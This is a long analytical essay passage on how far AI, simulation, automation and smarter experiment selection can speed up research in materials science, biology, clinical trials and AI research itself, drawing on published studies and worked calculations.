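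It also requires a lot of physical work. The head of the US nuclear security agency told the Senate in May 2026 that the agency runs more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year, according to the Russian state news agency TASS (*US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*). The country has carried out about that many explosive tests in its entire history. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, found that the agency had identified 46 investments in research facilities for the next 20 years (*National Nuclear Security Administration*, 2026). Three projects for underground experiments will cost about $3.3 billion by themselves.

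The programme suited simulation unusually well because it mostly had to maintain types of weapon that the laboratories had already tested. Simulations were less reliable for predicting something new. When the laboratories planned the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser for fusion experiments, the best simulations suggested that it could ignite its fuel. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the project had an original budget of just over $1 billion and ran years late. Reis and colleagues wrote in 2016 that ignition had still not happened, partly because tiny imperfections in the fuel capsule mattered far more than the early models implied. More runs of the same models could not have removed that error. The facility has since achieved ignition.

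The replacement is also harder to evaluate here than in aviation. Boeing could compare its predictions with the 11 wings in the wind tunnel, but nobody has exploded a maintained weapon to check the simulations. The evidence is instead the judgment of the responsible officials, who have certified the weapons every year and say they see no technical need for a test.

### How an algorithm picks the next experiment

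When no simulation is good enough, a laboratory can still run fewer experiments by choosing them well. Suppose a ceramics laboratory is looking for the strongest material, and its best sample so far scores 82 on a strength scale. Its statistical model predicts the score of each untried recipe, with a standard deviation that measures the prediction's uncertainty.

| Recipe | Predicted strength | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 82 | Expected improvement |
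|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 2 | 16% | 0.2 |
| B | 75 | 15 | 32% | 3.1 |
| C | 50 | 18 | 4% | 0.3 |

The *expected improvement* is the average amount by which a recipe would beat the current best, counting any result that falls short as zero. An algorithm for finding the strongest ceramic would choose B, even though B's predicted strength is lower than A's, because A can hardly beat 82 by much. Active learning, which is used to improve the model, would instead choose C, where the model's prediction is least certain.

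Researchers usually measure what such a method saves by its *acceleration factor*, the number of tests a baseline needs to reach a target divided by the number the method needs. A factor of 6 means one-sixth as many tests. The factor depends heavily on the target, and researchers can raise it just by choosing a more ambitious one. Suppose the baseline is random search and a fraction q of all recipes are good enough. Then n random tests all miss with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance of a hit reaches 50% at about n = 0.69/q. That is 69 tests for a recipe in the top 1% and 693 for one in the top 0.1%. If an algorithm needs 20 tests for the easier target and 40 for the harder one, its acceleration factor is about 3.5 for the first and 17 for the second.

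The median factor of 6 that Adesiji and colleagues found combines quite different comparisons. The table shows some of the factors in their review.

| Problem | Comparison | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Tough structures, physical tests | algorithm against a grid; target is the grid's best result | 18 |
| The same tests | the same, but the target is the algorithm's best result within its time budget | 56 |
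| Tough structures, physical tests | algorithm informed by simulation against one that starts from nothing | 10 |
| Tough structures, replayed from records | three algorithms against random search | 2, 4 and 8 |
| Battery electrolyte, replayed from records | algorithm against random search | 6 |
| The same records | random search against human choice | 1.3 |
| Thin metal films, simulated from earlier data | algorithm against random search | 100 |

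The factor of 100 for metal films compares 100 chosen experiments with 10,000 random ones, but all of them were run in a computer model built from earlier data. Only seven of the 33 factors in the review come from new physical experiments for both the algorithm and the baseline. Their median is 18, higher than the overall median, although several use a grid as the baseline, which no experienced scientist would work through blindly. People are the baseline in only two cases, and the factor is 1.3 in both. One of these compares people with random search, and the other is a problem with a single variable, where human intuition works well. There is therefore very little evidence on how many experiments an algorithm saves a competent specialist on a typical problem.

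The result in the third row of the table is encouraging because it comes from combining two kinds of substitution. A simulation that is too inaccurate to replace the experiments can still provide a starting point for the algorithm's search.

A large acceleration factor can also come with a small improvement in the result. In the physical tests of tough structures, the algorithm needed one-eighteenth as many experiments as the grid. But after equal numbers of experiments, its best structure was never more than about 1.2 times as tough as the best from random sampling. The possible gain depends on how far the best material exceeds a typical one, so if most structures are fairly tough, the algorithm finds a good one sooner but cannot find one that is much better. Algorithmic searches save the most experiments when good results are rare and the problem has many variables. Adesiji and colleagues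 also found in simulations that noisy measurements sharply increase the number of experiments needed when the peak is narrow.

The measure of success can even reverse which sampling method ranks higher. *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026) trained models to design the channel that guides a car window. With about 76,000 examples chosen by active learning, the models explained 98% of the variation in the data, a level that random sampling never reached within 100,000. Active learning's mean squared error was 37% lower than that of the best random sample, but its mean absolute error was about 25% higher. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so active learning had apparently avoided the worst mistakes but made slightly larger ordinary ones. The study found no upper limit on the acceleration factor when success was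 measured by explained variation, but random sampling did better with fewer examples when it was measured by mean absolute error.

Saving tests doesn't always save time either, since the algorithm needs the results of earlier tests before it can choose the next ones. If random search needs 600 tests, each test takes a week, and the laboratory can run 100 at once, the search takes six weeks. An algorithm with a factor of 6 needs 100 tests, but if it chooses them one at a time, they take 100 weeks. In batches of 20, they take five weeks, provided that choosing in batches doesn't increase the number needed. The laboratory then uses a sixth of the material but works only 1.2 times as fast as with random search.

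### A-Lab and the predicted materials

In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory became the best-known *self-driving laboratory*, where machines run the experiments that an algorithm chooses. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes how it combined computed predictions, recipes from the literature, active learning, robots and automated analysis. Its developers reported that in 17 days it made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted.

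Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the results and concluded in 2024 that none of the compounds was new. They thought about two-thirds were probably known materials in which different kinds of metal atom share the same positions at random. The computer predictions had given each kind of atom its own position, which made the materials look new. The robots had mixed and heated powders quickly, but the analysis of what they had made was not reliable enough.

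The dispute also affects how useful predicted materials are. At the A-Lab's pace, one laboratory would need about 300 years to try the 380,000 crystal structures that GNoME predicted to be stable. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. A list of candidates speeds up research only if a laboratory can tell which few are worth trying and then identify what it makes.

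### What improved in the OpenAI experiments

Two later projects chose goals that are much easier to measure. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that the language model GPT-5 improved the efficiency of a molecular cloning procedure 79-fold. In cloning, biologists join pieces of DNA and put them into bacteria, which copy them. The model proposed changes, scientists at the start-up Red Queen Bio carried them out, and the model received the results.

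A fixed amount of DNA yielded 79 times as many correct clones, confirmed by sequencing, but the procedure didn't become 79 times faster. A cloning job can take up to a week, according to Asimov Press, because it has several steps that each take hours or a day. A biologist who needs only one correct clone doesn't get it any sooner when the dish contains 79. Someone who wants a million variants of a gene benefits much more, because each variant needs its own clone and the same DNA now yields many more clones.

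GPT-5 worked on the two stages of the procedure separately. For joining the DNA, it proposed 44 reactions over five rounds, and the best, which added two proteins to the mixture, gave 2.6 times as many clones. For getting the DNA into the bacteria, it made 13 suggestions in a single round, and the best, concentrating the cells beforehand, gave 36 times as many. Most of the gain therefore came from one batch of suggestions that did not draw on earlier results.

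The first tests measured each reaction only once. When the scientists repeated the eight most successful reactions, many of the gains shrank. This is expected, because the best of many noisy measurements is usually partly due to luck, and a faster laboratory produces more such lucky results to check. OpenAI says the improvements are specific to its set-up, and it doesn't expect the new way of joining DNA to compete with the standard one for most uses.

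A robot also carried out one of the improved procedures. Its gain over the standard version was 2.13-fold, close to the 2.39-fold gain when people did the work, but the robot produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies. That may be good enough for comparing two procedures, but it would be a serious loss when making material for the next experiment.

In the other project, GPT-5 designed experiments for the robotic laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company. The aim was to make a glowing protein more cheaply in a mixture of cell components, without living cells. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports more than 36,000 different mixtures in two months, or about 600 a day. WKNO's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* reports more than 30,000 experiments in six months, or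 about 170 a day.

The cost of making the protein fell by about 40% compared with an earlier result from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford, so a dollar now buys about 1.7 times as much of it. This improves a useful technique, and the new mixture is on sale. But the saving is in the production cost of one test protein, which biologists often use because it is easy to measure, not in the overall cost of research.

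The cloning project tried 57 variants and improved its result 79-fold, while the protein project tried more than 36,000 and improved its result 1.7-fold. The two projects measured different things and started from different baselines, and Jewett's group had presumably already found the easy gains, but the comparison still shows why the number of experiments is a poor guide to progress.

People remained involved in both projects. Ginkgo's founders told WKNO that people still have to supply the right questions and constraints. GPT-5 once included so many ingredients in a mixture that it specified a negative amount of water. The technicians noticed and ran the experiments at a slightly larger volume.

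A laboratory gains most from using robots to run more tests per day and choosing experiments carefully so that fewer are needed. Some observers think that scale matters more than careful choice. Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, expects biology to advance through industrialised trial and error, with computers finding patterns that nobody understands. But trial and error alone quickly runs out of capacity. Ten ingredients at five possible concentrations each make almost 10 million mixtures, which would take a laboratory 45 years to test at 600 a day.

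### Renting a laboratory

Robots also let scientists run experiments without owning the equipment. In March 2026 Ginkgo opened a service that accepts experiments from researchers anywhere, at prices from $39 a run. The US Department of Energy is paying for a laboratory with 97 robots at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State, due to open by 2030, according to Scientific American. With access to shared robots, a small university group could pay a fee instead of buying expensive equipment. Total experimental capacity grows only if someone builds more machines or the existing ones stand idle less.

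Whether automation pays depends mostly on repetition. Setting up a robot for a new procedure has a fixed cost, and each run then costs less than it would by hand. The laboratory breaks even after

set-up cost / (cost per run by hand − cost per run by robot)

runs. Suppose the set-up costs $50,000, a run costs $300 by hand and the robot does it for $50. The robot pays for itself after 200 runs. A remote laboratory can reach that number by combining customers, since 100 groups that each need two runs also make 200. If AI writes the robot's instructions and cuts the set-up to $5,000, 20 runs are enough. But for an experiment that someone will do only once, the set-up would have to cost less than $250.

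Ashu Singhal, a co-founder of the laboratory software company Benchling, told R&D World that experiments fall roughly into thirds. One third is repetitive, well-defined work that a company can fully automate in-house. Another third makes sense to send to an outside contractor. The rest is one-off work that may never be worth automating, so he doesn't expect people ever to leave the laboratory completely.

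If each third took the same amount of time, fully automating the repetitive work would make research 1.5 times as fast overall, and making the outsourced third instant as well would make it three times as fast. In Benjamin F. Jones's model, the maximum speedup would be ninefold if all the money and staff freed by automation could move to the one-off work. The thirds are rough proportions from Singhal, whose company sells software to both people and machines. They are shares of experiments rather than of time, and a repetitive assay run a thousand times may take up less of a scientist's year than one awkward experiment.

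Companies have made large gains in the repetitive third. Merck's group that tests patient samples from vaccine trials reported a tenfold gain in efficiency after rebuilding its work around automation. But across the industry, the effect of AI on laboratory work still seems small. In a survey by the Pistoia Alliance, a non-profit, only 1% of life-science professionals said AI was valuable in the wet lab, while 54% said it was benefiting teams working on regulatory submissions and reporting.

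The one-off third could shrink if robots became versatile enough to need almost no set-up. The head of Medra, a robotics company, says its systems can already operate more than 75% of the instruments scientists use. Language models also reduce how much special software a laboratory has to write. But *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that using them requires higher reliability, because a wrong command to a machine can break equipment or waste scarce material.

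Automation also does little to lower the price of materials. To test a designed protein with 1,000 building blocks, a laboratory needs a gene of 3,000 DNA letters. According to Asimov Press, a letter cost about $20 in 2000 and costs about $0.10 now, so the price of such a gene has fallen from about $60,000 to $300. But the price stopped falling around 2020. If a test requires a $300 gene and $300 of labour, replacing the labour with a free robot only doubles the number of tests a budget can pay for. Cheaper DNA synthesis would help every laboratory that designs proteins, with or without robots.

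Even a well-equipped automated laboratory can miss something that nobody thought to measure. Sam Rodriques, who heads the AI research organisation FutureHouse, describes a project that kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket into the dishes, which took six months to discover. Rodriques argues that to find the leak, a robot would have to pick up the dish and notice an oily film that isn't supposed to be there. A robot with a camera might manage this one day, but only if the AI controlling it treats an unexpected film as worth investigating.

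## Waiting time in biology and medicine

A laboratory with enough robots can grow a thousand cell cultures side by side, but each culture still takes as long to grow as it would alone. This growing time is an example of *serial time*, the time taken by steps that must follow one another. Serial time is the hardest input to replace because nobody can buy more of it. Extra staff, machines or thinking can only help by removing some of the steps, reordering them or finding quicker ones.

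According to Asimov Press, the bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes and human cells about once a day. Growing a million cells from one takes 20 doublings, which is less than seven hours for the bacterium and 20 days for human cells. A laboratory that starts with a thousand human cells needs only ten doublings, so starting with more cells can halve the wait. This doesn't work if all the cells have to descend from one edited cell. Switching to a faster organism sometimes helps. The bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* doubles every 9.4 minutes and might replace *E. coli* for copying DNA, but it can't replace human neurons in research on how they age.

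### The critical path

The *critical path* of a project is the longest chain of steps in which each step must wait for the one before it. The project cannot be finished in less time than this chain takes. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a compound slows memory loss in mice.

| Step | Weeks | Can start after |
|---|---|---|
| Design the study | 4 | – |
| Breed the mice | 12 | design |
| Make the compound | 8 | design |
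| Write the analysis software | 6 | design |
| Treat the mice | 26 | mice and compound |
| Analyse the results | 6 | treatment and software |

The steps add up to 62 weeks, but the project takes 48 because some of them run in parallel. The critical path consists of design, breeding, treatment and analysis. If AI writes the software in a minute, the project still takes 48 weeks, because writing the software is not on that path. If AI also does the design and the final analysis instantly, the project takes 38 weeks, a speed-up of about 1.26. Buying mice that are ready for treatment would save only 4 of the 12 weeks of breeding, because treatment could not start until the compound was ready.

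With ten times as many mice, the laboratory could test ten compounds at once, but the first result would still arrive after 48 weeks. Thinking can replace serial time mainly by reducing the number of rounds. If an AI system chose the compounds well enough to cut the rounds of treatment from four to two, it would save a year.

### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei predicted that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He counts those 5 to 10 years from when there is an AI that does everything a biologist does, including running experiments through robots or human assistants.

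Amodei accepts that the physical world will hold such AI back at first. Experiments take days or weeks on cells, months on animals and years on people. Over time, he expects AI to find ways around many of these limits, such as by inventing cell tests that answer questions which now require live animals. AlphaFold is a good precedent, since it replaced months of laboratory work for many proteins. But someone has to check a fast method against the slow one. To trust a cell test that predicts how patients will be doing in five years, researchers need data on patients followed for that long. Old records and stored samples sometimes provide this. For cancer, according to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, nothing like the Protein Data Bank exists, and the missing data can accumulate only at the pace of natural ageing. Amodei calls the speed at which AI gets around such limits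 the key question, and offers guesses rather than a measured rate.

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a technique for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Suppose the share is exactly half, and AI makes such discoveries ten times as frequent while everything else stays the same. If total progress is the sum of the two halves, biology moves 5.5 times as fast. If every advance needs both a new technique and slow work to apply it, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of only 1.8 times. Amodei thinks the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from these techniques, but the history of drug development suggests that it can follow very slowly. Teslo points out in *Clinic-in-the-Loop* that the cost of bringing a drug to market has doubled about every nine years since the 1950s, despite great advances in basic science.

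Amodei also argues that talent limits the rate of major discoveries more than equipment or money does. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, frequently on small budgets, and many of the discoveries could have been made years earlier. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that took some 25 years to become a tool for editing genes. Part of that delay came from missing knowledge. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA sequences in the 1980s, but no experiment showed that they protect bacteria from viruses until 2007, and the first edits of human cells followed about six years later. But the first good evidence of their purpose came without a new experiment, from comparing them with virus sequences already in databases. An AI system could have made that comparison as soon as the data were available.

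Amodei thinks most major discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue hundreds at once. Running more projects in parallel increases total progress, but each project still needs some minimum number of experiments done one after another. This is why Amodei is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of a hundred years in one.

Finally, a drug has to get through trials. Amodei allows about a year for each drug and a few tries, which would fit into a decade. But clinical development took a median of ten years in 2025. At that pace, a drug that entered trials on the day powerful AI arrived would reach patients just as the decade ended, with no time for a second try. Knowledge of biology could still advance as fast as Amodei predicts, but the cures depend mostly on how far trials can speed up.

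### The Vienna estimate

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, a team led from the Medical University of Vienna, made a more explicit calculation in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2026). They collected 20 speed-ups for particular research tasks from 16 publications, and the figures fell into two clusters. They used the lower cluster to set a factor of 2 for what current AI can do, in both thinking and laboratory work. They used the higher cluster to set the potential of future AI that needs hardly any supervision, at 100 for thinking and 25 for laboratory work.

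Their formula is

project time = compressible time / speed-up + incompressible time

They apply it to an imaginary three-year project, about the length of a PhD.

| Part of the project | Months today | With current AI | With future AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work | 24 | 12 | 0.24 |
| Laboratory work that can go faster | 9 | 4.5 | 0.36 |
| Biological waiting | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 36 | 19.5 | 3.6 |
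| Speed-up | – | 1.8 | 10 |

Future AI would make the project about 3 times as fast if it did only the cognitive work, and 1.3 times as fast if it did only the laboratory work.

The tenfold result depends much less on the factors of 100 and 25 than on the three months of biological waiting. If the factors were 10 and 5, the project would take 7.2 months, still a speed-up of 5. If they were infinite, the speed-up would be 12. With one month of waiting, the speed-up would be 21, and with six months it would be 5.6. Hebenstreit and colleagues chose three months for illustration, so someone would have to measure the waiting time in a typical project to find out whether it would go ten times as fast.

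Some of the task figures also fit the formula badly. One comes from a robot that carried out 688 chemistry experiments in eight days. People would have needed half a day for each, or 344 days in total, which gives a factor of about 40. But the robot handled 16 samples at a time, so a chemist who has to see each result before choosing the next experiment would gain far less. Another figure comes from an AI system that wrote encyclopedia-style articles in 8 minutes, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. Writing such articles is a small part of the cognitive work in a project.

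The 24 months of cognitive work also include waiting for other people. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite averages of 50 to 138 days for ethics approval and 199 days from preprint to publication. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours on it. If ethics approval still took 50 days and publication 199, the project would take almost 12 months even with future AI, and the speed-up would fall from 10-fold to about 3-fold. But other scientists can read a preprint on the day it appears, so the 199 days delay the researcher's publication more than they delay the field.

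Eight senior researchers, each of whom had led a project published in a leading journal, assessed the speed-up factors estimated for future AI. These projects had taken six years on average, with 73% of the time spent on cognitive tasks. All seven who rated experimental design thought a factor of 100 was too high, as did seven of eight for generating hypotheses. Seven of eight also thought a factor of 25 was too high for carrying out experiments. One remarked that "the blood sampling of 200 individuals simply takes a definite time". The researchers found large gains more plausible in paperwork, where four of seven accepted the factor for ethics approval and four of eight accepted the one for writing papers. All eight considered the scientific community's ability to absorb results at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial.

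Eight people are too few for a reliable survey, and they were judging technology that didn't exist yet. Their doubts about hypotheses and design hardly affect the total, since speeding up all cognitive work by even a factor of 10 still gives an overall speed-up of about 6. Doubts about the laboratory matter more if they mean that more than three months can't be shortened.

Hebenstreit and colleagues leave out substitution by assuming that scientists will keep doing the same experiments. They exclude both simulations that replace experiments and the use of AI to select fewer of them, though they acknowledge that either could reduce the last three months. The tenfold figure is therefore an estimate for automation alone, and it could be too low for fields where computation can replace experiments.

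### Could a trial take a year?

Drug development has much longer waits than a PhD project. Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* estimates that work before human testing takes 4 to 7 years and trials take about 10.5 years. Nobody may change the molecule during the trials. So far, AI has had the most effect on the work before trials. In a survey of 80 industry leaders and insiders, reported in Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development*, AI cut the time and cost of preclinical work by as much as 70%. If preclinical work takes 5.5 years and trials take ten, a 70% cut in preclinical time would make the whole programme 1.33 times as fast.

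Trials have recently become slower. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), written by an executive of IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, reports that clinical development took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months per trial, up from 14.9.

Amodei's explanation is that most drugs barely work, so it takes a huge study to tell whether they work at all. Drugs designed by powerful AI would have larger effects, and their trials would be quicker. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replied to this argument after Amodei repeated it on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. (Teslo has Amodei predict trials of one year. In the transcript it is the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, who supposes a year, and Amodei says that trials will go much faster but "not infinitely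 fast". Since the 2024 essay does allow about a year per drug, the disagreement is real.)

Teslo objects that Amodei confuses how likely a trial is to succeed with how long it takes. About one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches approval, and AI may well improve on that. But however good a drug is, the body still needs time to process it, and side effects still take time to appear.

Osteoporosis is Teslo's main example. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and results in these rats predict so well which drugs work that 83.7% of the large final trials succeed, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. These trials still enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because fractures are rare and researchers have to wait for enough of them. Amodei's reasoning implies that such trials should be easy. Only two osteoporosis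 drugs are now in late-stage development.

The distinction is sound, but success rates matter more than Teslo's argument suggests. If two drugs in ten succeed instead of one, the same trials produce twice as many new medicines a year, although each still takes ten years to arrive. It is unclear whether AI has begun to raise the success rate. IQVIA (2026) finds higher success rates at small companies built around AI, but no effect on overall speed. Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026) cites a 2025 paper in which AI-discovered drugs failed in mid-stage trials about as often as other drugs.

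### Larger effects and fewer patients

The time a better drug saves follows from a standard rule for trial size. For the usual levels of confidence, a trial with two equal groups needs about 32/d² patients, where d is the drug's average benefit divided by the standard deviation of outcomes among patients. The table is for a trial that enrols 50 patients a month and treats each for 18 months.

| Effect (d) | Patients | Months to enrol | Months in total |
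|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 800 | 16 | 34 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 4 | 22 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 1 | 19 |

Quadrupling the effect cuts the number of patients to a sixteenth, but the trial becomes only 1.8 times as fast, because each patient still takes the drug for 18 months. A very strong drug might show its benefit sooner, but its rarer harms would still take as long to appear, and finding them takes many patients. If none of 50 patients suffers a certain harm, doctors can be 95% sure only that it affects fewer than about 6% of people. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 requires 3,000 patients without the harm.

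Amodei's example of a fast approval is the Covid vaccines, which took nine months. They were very effective, but other factors also sped up their approval. The virus was so widespread that Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people recorded the 170 infections it needed within months. Companies also overlapped steps that normally follow one another, and built up production before they knew the results.

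Choosing patients more carefully can also increase d. More than 95% of new dementia treatments fail, which the University of Cambridge attributes partly to how much patients vary in their symptoms, decline and response. If AI could pick out a group in which the effect is twice as large, the trial would need a quarter of the patients. But if only one patient in four belonged to that group, finding enough of them would take just as long.

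Spending more money to enroll more participants can shorten a trial that has to wait for rare events. Suppose an osteoporosis trial needs 300 fractures and 1% of participants break a bone each year. The trial would take three years with 10,000 participants and one year with 30,000. At roughly $50,000 a person, the lower end of Teslo's range, the 20,000 extra participants would cost up to $1 billion. The shorter trial would also miss any benefit or harm that takes more than a year to appear.

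### Early markers

Researchers can measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures. Regulators call such a stand-in a *surrogate endpoint*. Using one means a trial needs fewer patients as well as less time, because every participant provides a measurement, while only a few break a bone.

Early markers also affect which diseases companies work on. In a 2015 study of cancer research cited by Teslo, regulators relied on early markers in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment. The study estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%.

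But a drug can improve a marker without improving the outcome, as happened with bone density. Riggs and colleagues reported in 1990 that four years of sodium fluoride raised women's spinal bone density by about 35%. Spinal fractures did not fall significantly, and other fractures became more common. Low density predicts fractures well among untreated people, but fluoride made bone denser without making it stronger. Besides a strong correlation between marker and outcome, researchers therefore need trials of several drugs that measured both, to see whether the drugs that improve the marker most also prevent the most fractures.

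Osteoporosis has the long trials needed to validate a marker, but it still took 12 years of work to qualify bone density as an endpoint. Teslo blames data scattered among companies, weak funding for work that benefits every competitor, and a slow, opaque approval process. AI could have shortened the analysis, but not the negotiations over the data. Hardly any such trials exist for ageing, so someone would have to run them first.

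### Simulated control patients

Half the patients in a typical trial receive a placebo or the standard treatment. A model trained on data from past patients could predict their outcomes, and researchers can use such predictions in two quite different ways.

The cautious way keeps a randomised control group and uses the predictions to remove some of the random variation between patients. A correlation of 0.5 between predicted and actual outcomes cuts the number of patients needed by 25%, according to the formula for the value of predictions in a survey. The 800-patient trial then needs 600 patients and takes 30 months instead of 34. If the predictions are poor, the researchers lose little, because they still compare treated patients with real control patients.

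The bolder approach drops the control group. If a model could predict exactly the average outcome without the drug, 200 treated patients would provide the same precision as 800 patients split between two groups, and the trial would take 22 months. But any error in that prediction shifts the estimated effect by the same amount. If the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, a prediction that is off by 0.1 makes the drug look half as effective as it is, or one and a half times as effective.

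Using records of earlier patients in place of a control group has misled doctors before. In the 1980s and 1990s, women with breast cancer who received very high doses of chemotherapy and a bone-marrow transplant appeared to do much better than earlier patients. Tens of thousands of women had the treatment before randomised trials found no overall gain in survival. The women selected for transplants had been healthier to start with. Models with more detailed records can correct for some of these differences, but only the ones that were recorded. Dropping the control group is safest when the course of the disease is very predictable and the drug's effect is large, but a randomised trial would also need few patients in those cases.

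### Computer models in place of animals

Axios expects US policy to shift more safety testing from animals to computer models and lab-grown human tissue. Computer models already do better on some narrow questions. Passini and colleagues (2017) simulated the electrical activity of human heart cells and correctly classified 89% of 62 drugs by whether they disturb the heart's rhythm, which was more accurate than animal tests. They could do this because biologists had spent decades measuring the channels that carry the current, but nobody understands the liver or the immune system in as much detail.

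Skipping a year of animal tests would shorten a 15.5-year programme by about 6%. A model that predicted human responses better than animals do would help much more, because fewer drugs would fail later. If every disease had a model as good as the rats used for osteoporosis, and the success rate of final trials rose from 57.8% to 83.7%, the same number of trials would yield 1.45 times as many successes.

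Such a model has to learn from human data. Teslo notes that most AI systems for drug development are trained on data from cells in dishes and from animals, so they can inherit the faults of both. The sceptics cited by Axios think the failure rate could stay around 90% for this reason. Teslo proposes running many more small, early trials that measure a lot in each patient, since these take less time than the large final trials and teach researchers more about the disease.

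### Delays that are not biological

A large part of the ten years does not depend on how fast drugs act. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) names slow enrolment and the gaps between trials as two of the main causes of delay, and those gaps grew by three months in 2025. During a gap, the company decides whether to continue, plans the next trial and prepares the sites.

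AI can already do some of this work. The company Formation Bio says it can cut the length of a trial by up to half by speeding up recruitment, regulatory filings and analysis (Perrigo, 2026, *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials*). The treatment period stays the same. A guest on the podcast Cheeky Pint described a trial report that normally takes nine weeks. Claude, Anthropic's model, drafted it in five minutes, and a person then spent a few days checking it. Estimates for whole programmes are more modest. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026) describes a model by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development in which an AI agent that monitors trials saves about ten weeks on a cancer drug, or 2% of a ten-year programme.

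Other delays come from rules. In Australia most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator, while in the United States the regulator also reviews the plan. Industry leaders told Teslo that Australian sites begin treating patients about twice as fast, though this rests on informal interviews. Amodei also wants faster approval, and worries that AI will discover drugs faster than regulators can process them. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) proposes that regulators state which uncertainty each requirement is meant to resolve, accept models or smaller studies where these can resolve it, and require a randomised trial only where nothing else can.

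How much time such reforms could save depends on the disease. If a ten-year programme spends a total of three years treating and following patients, removing every other delay would make it 3.3 times as fast. An antibiotic that cures an infection in two weeks involves almost no biological waiting, so a year from first patient to approval is conceivable. In Alzheimer's disease, the brain begins to change 15 to 25 years before the first symptoms. A trial of a preventive drug would have to follow people for more than five years whatever the rules, unless researchers first find a reliable early marker.

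## Whether AI labour can replace computing power in AI research

AI research uses a great deal of computing power, though it involves no patients or growing cells. A researcher who thinks of a better way to train language models usually has to train one to find out whether the idea works. AI systems can now do much of the thinking and coding behind such a trial. How much faster would algorithms improve if this labour became abundant while *experimental compute*, the computing power used to run trials, stayed the same?

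Better algorithms make AI systems more capable and cheaper to run. More and better AI systems can then work as researchers and improve the algorithms again. If this loop keeps accelerating without new hardware, it is called a *software intelligence explosion*. Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks such an explosion is possible, but regards the shortage of computing power for experiments as the best objection.

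### The objection from experiments

The informal objection is that machine learning is an empirical subject, so nobody can tell by reasoning alone which ideas will work. Careful planning gets more out of each experiment, but only up to a point. Past that point, extra researchers add almost nothing, and progress would slow because good ideas get harder to find and each one takes more experiments than the last.

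Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, so it borrowed one from American manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval (2014) had put σ between labour and capital there at 0.7, which corresponds to ρ = −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that a software-only acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson reconstructs the argument using the CES function with equal weights, which gives a ceiling of about 6. A company's algorithms could then never improve more than about six times as fast as they do now, however many AI researchers it had and however brilliant they were. Other estimates of ρ from the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings from just under 2 to about 100.

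Davidson distrusts all of these figures, partly because economists estimate them from short periods and small changes in the mix of inputs. The more interesting replies are about AI research itself.

### Getting more from the same chips

Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas, only one of which works, and a full test of each takes one unit of computing. Testing them all uses ten units per success. If AI researchers watch every run and stop the nine failures a fifth of the way through, the laboratory uses 2.8 units. If a test at one-hundredth of the size reliably picks out the winner, it uses only 1.1. In this invented example, labour replaces much of the computing power, but as long as the winner needs one full test, the laboratory can't cut its computing more than tenfold this way. To cut it further, the laboratory has to come up with better ideas or find a way to do without the full test.

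Forethought's list of ways to replace computing power with labour in AI research includes stopping experiments early and running smaller ones. Davidson adds designing experiments better, finding better ideas for algorithms, and optimising every part of the software. A washing-machine factory has no obvious equivalent of a smaller experiment, so Davidson expects estimates from manufacturing to exaggerate the computing bottleneck.

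More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing that experiments need. If a new algorithm halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on such models with the same chips. The economists' formula holds one input fixed while the other grows, but here AI labour and effective computing power grow together.

A sceptic can answer that only *near-frontier experiments* count, meaning those that use, say, 1% as much computing as the largest training runs. These experiments grow as models grow. Davidson responds that researchers may be able to extrapolate from much smaller runs, and that the argument seems inconsistent with past progress. Over the past decade the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen, yet algorithms kept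 improving.

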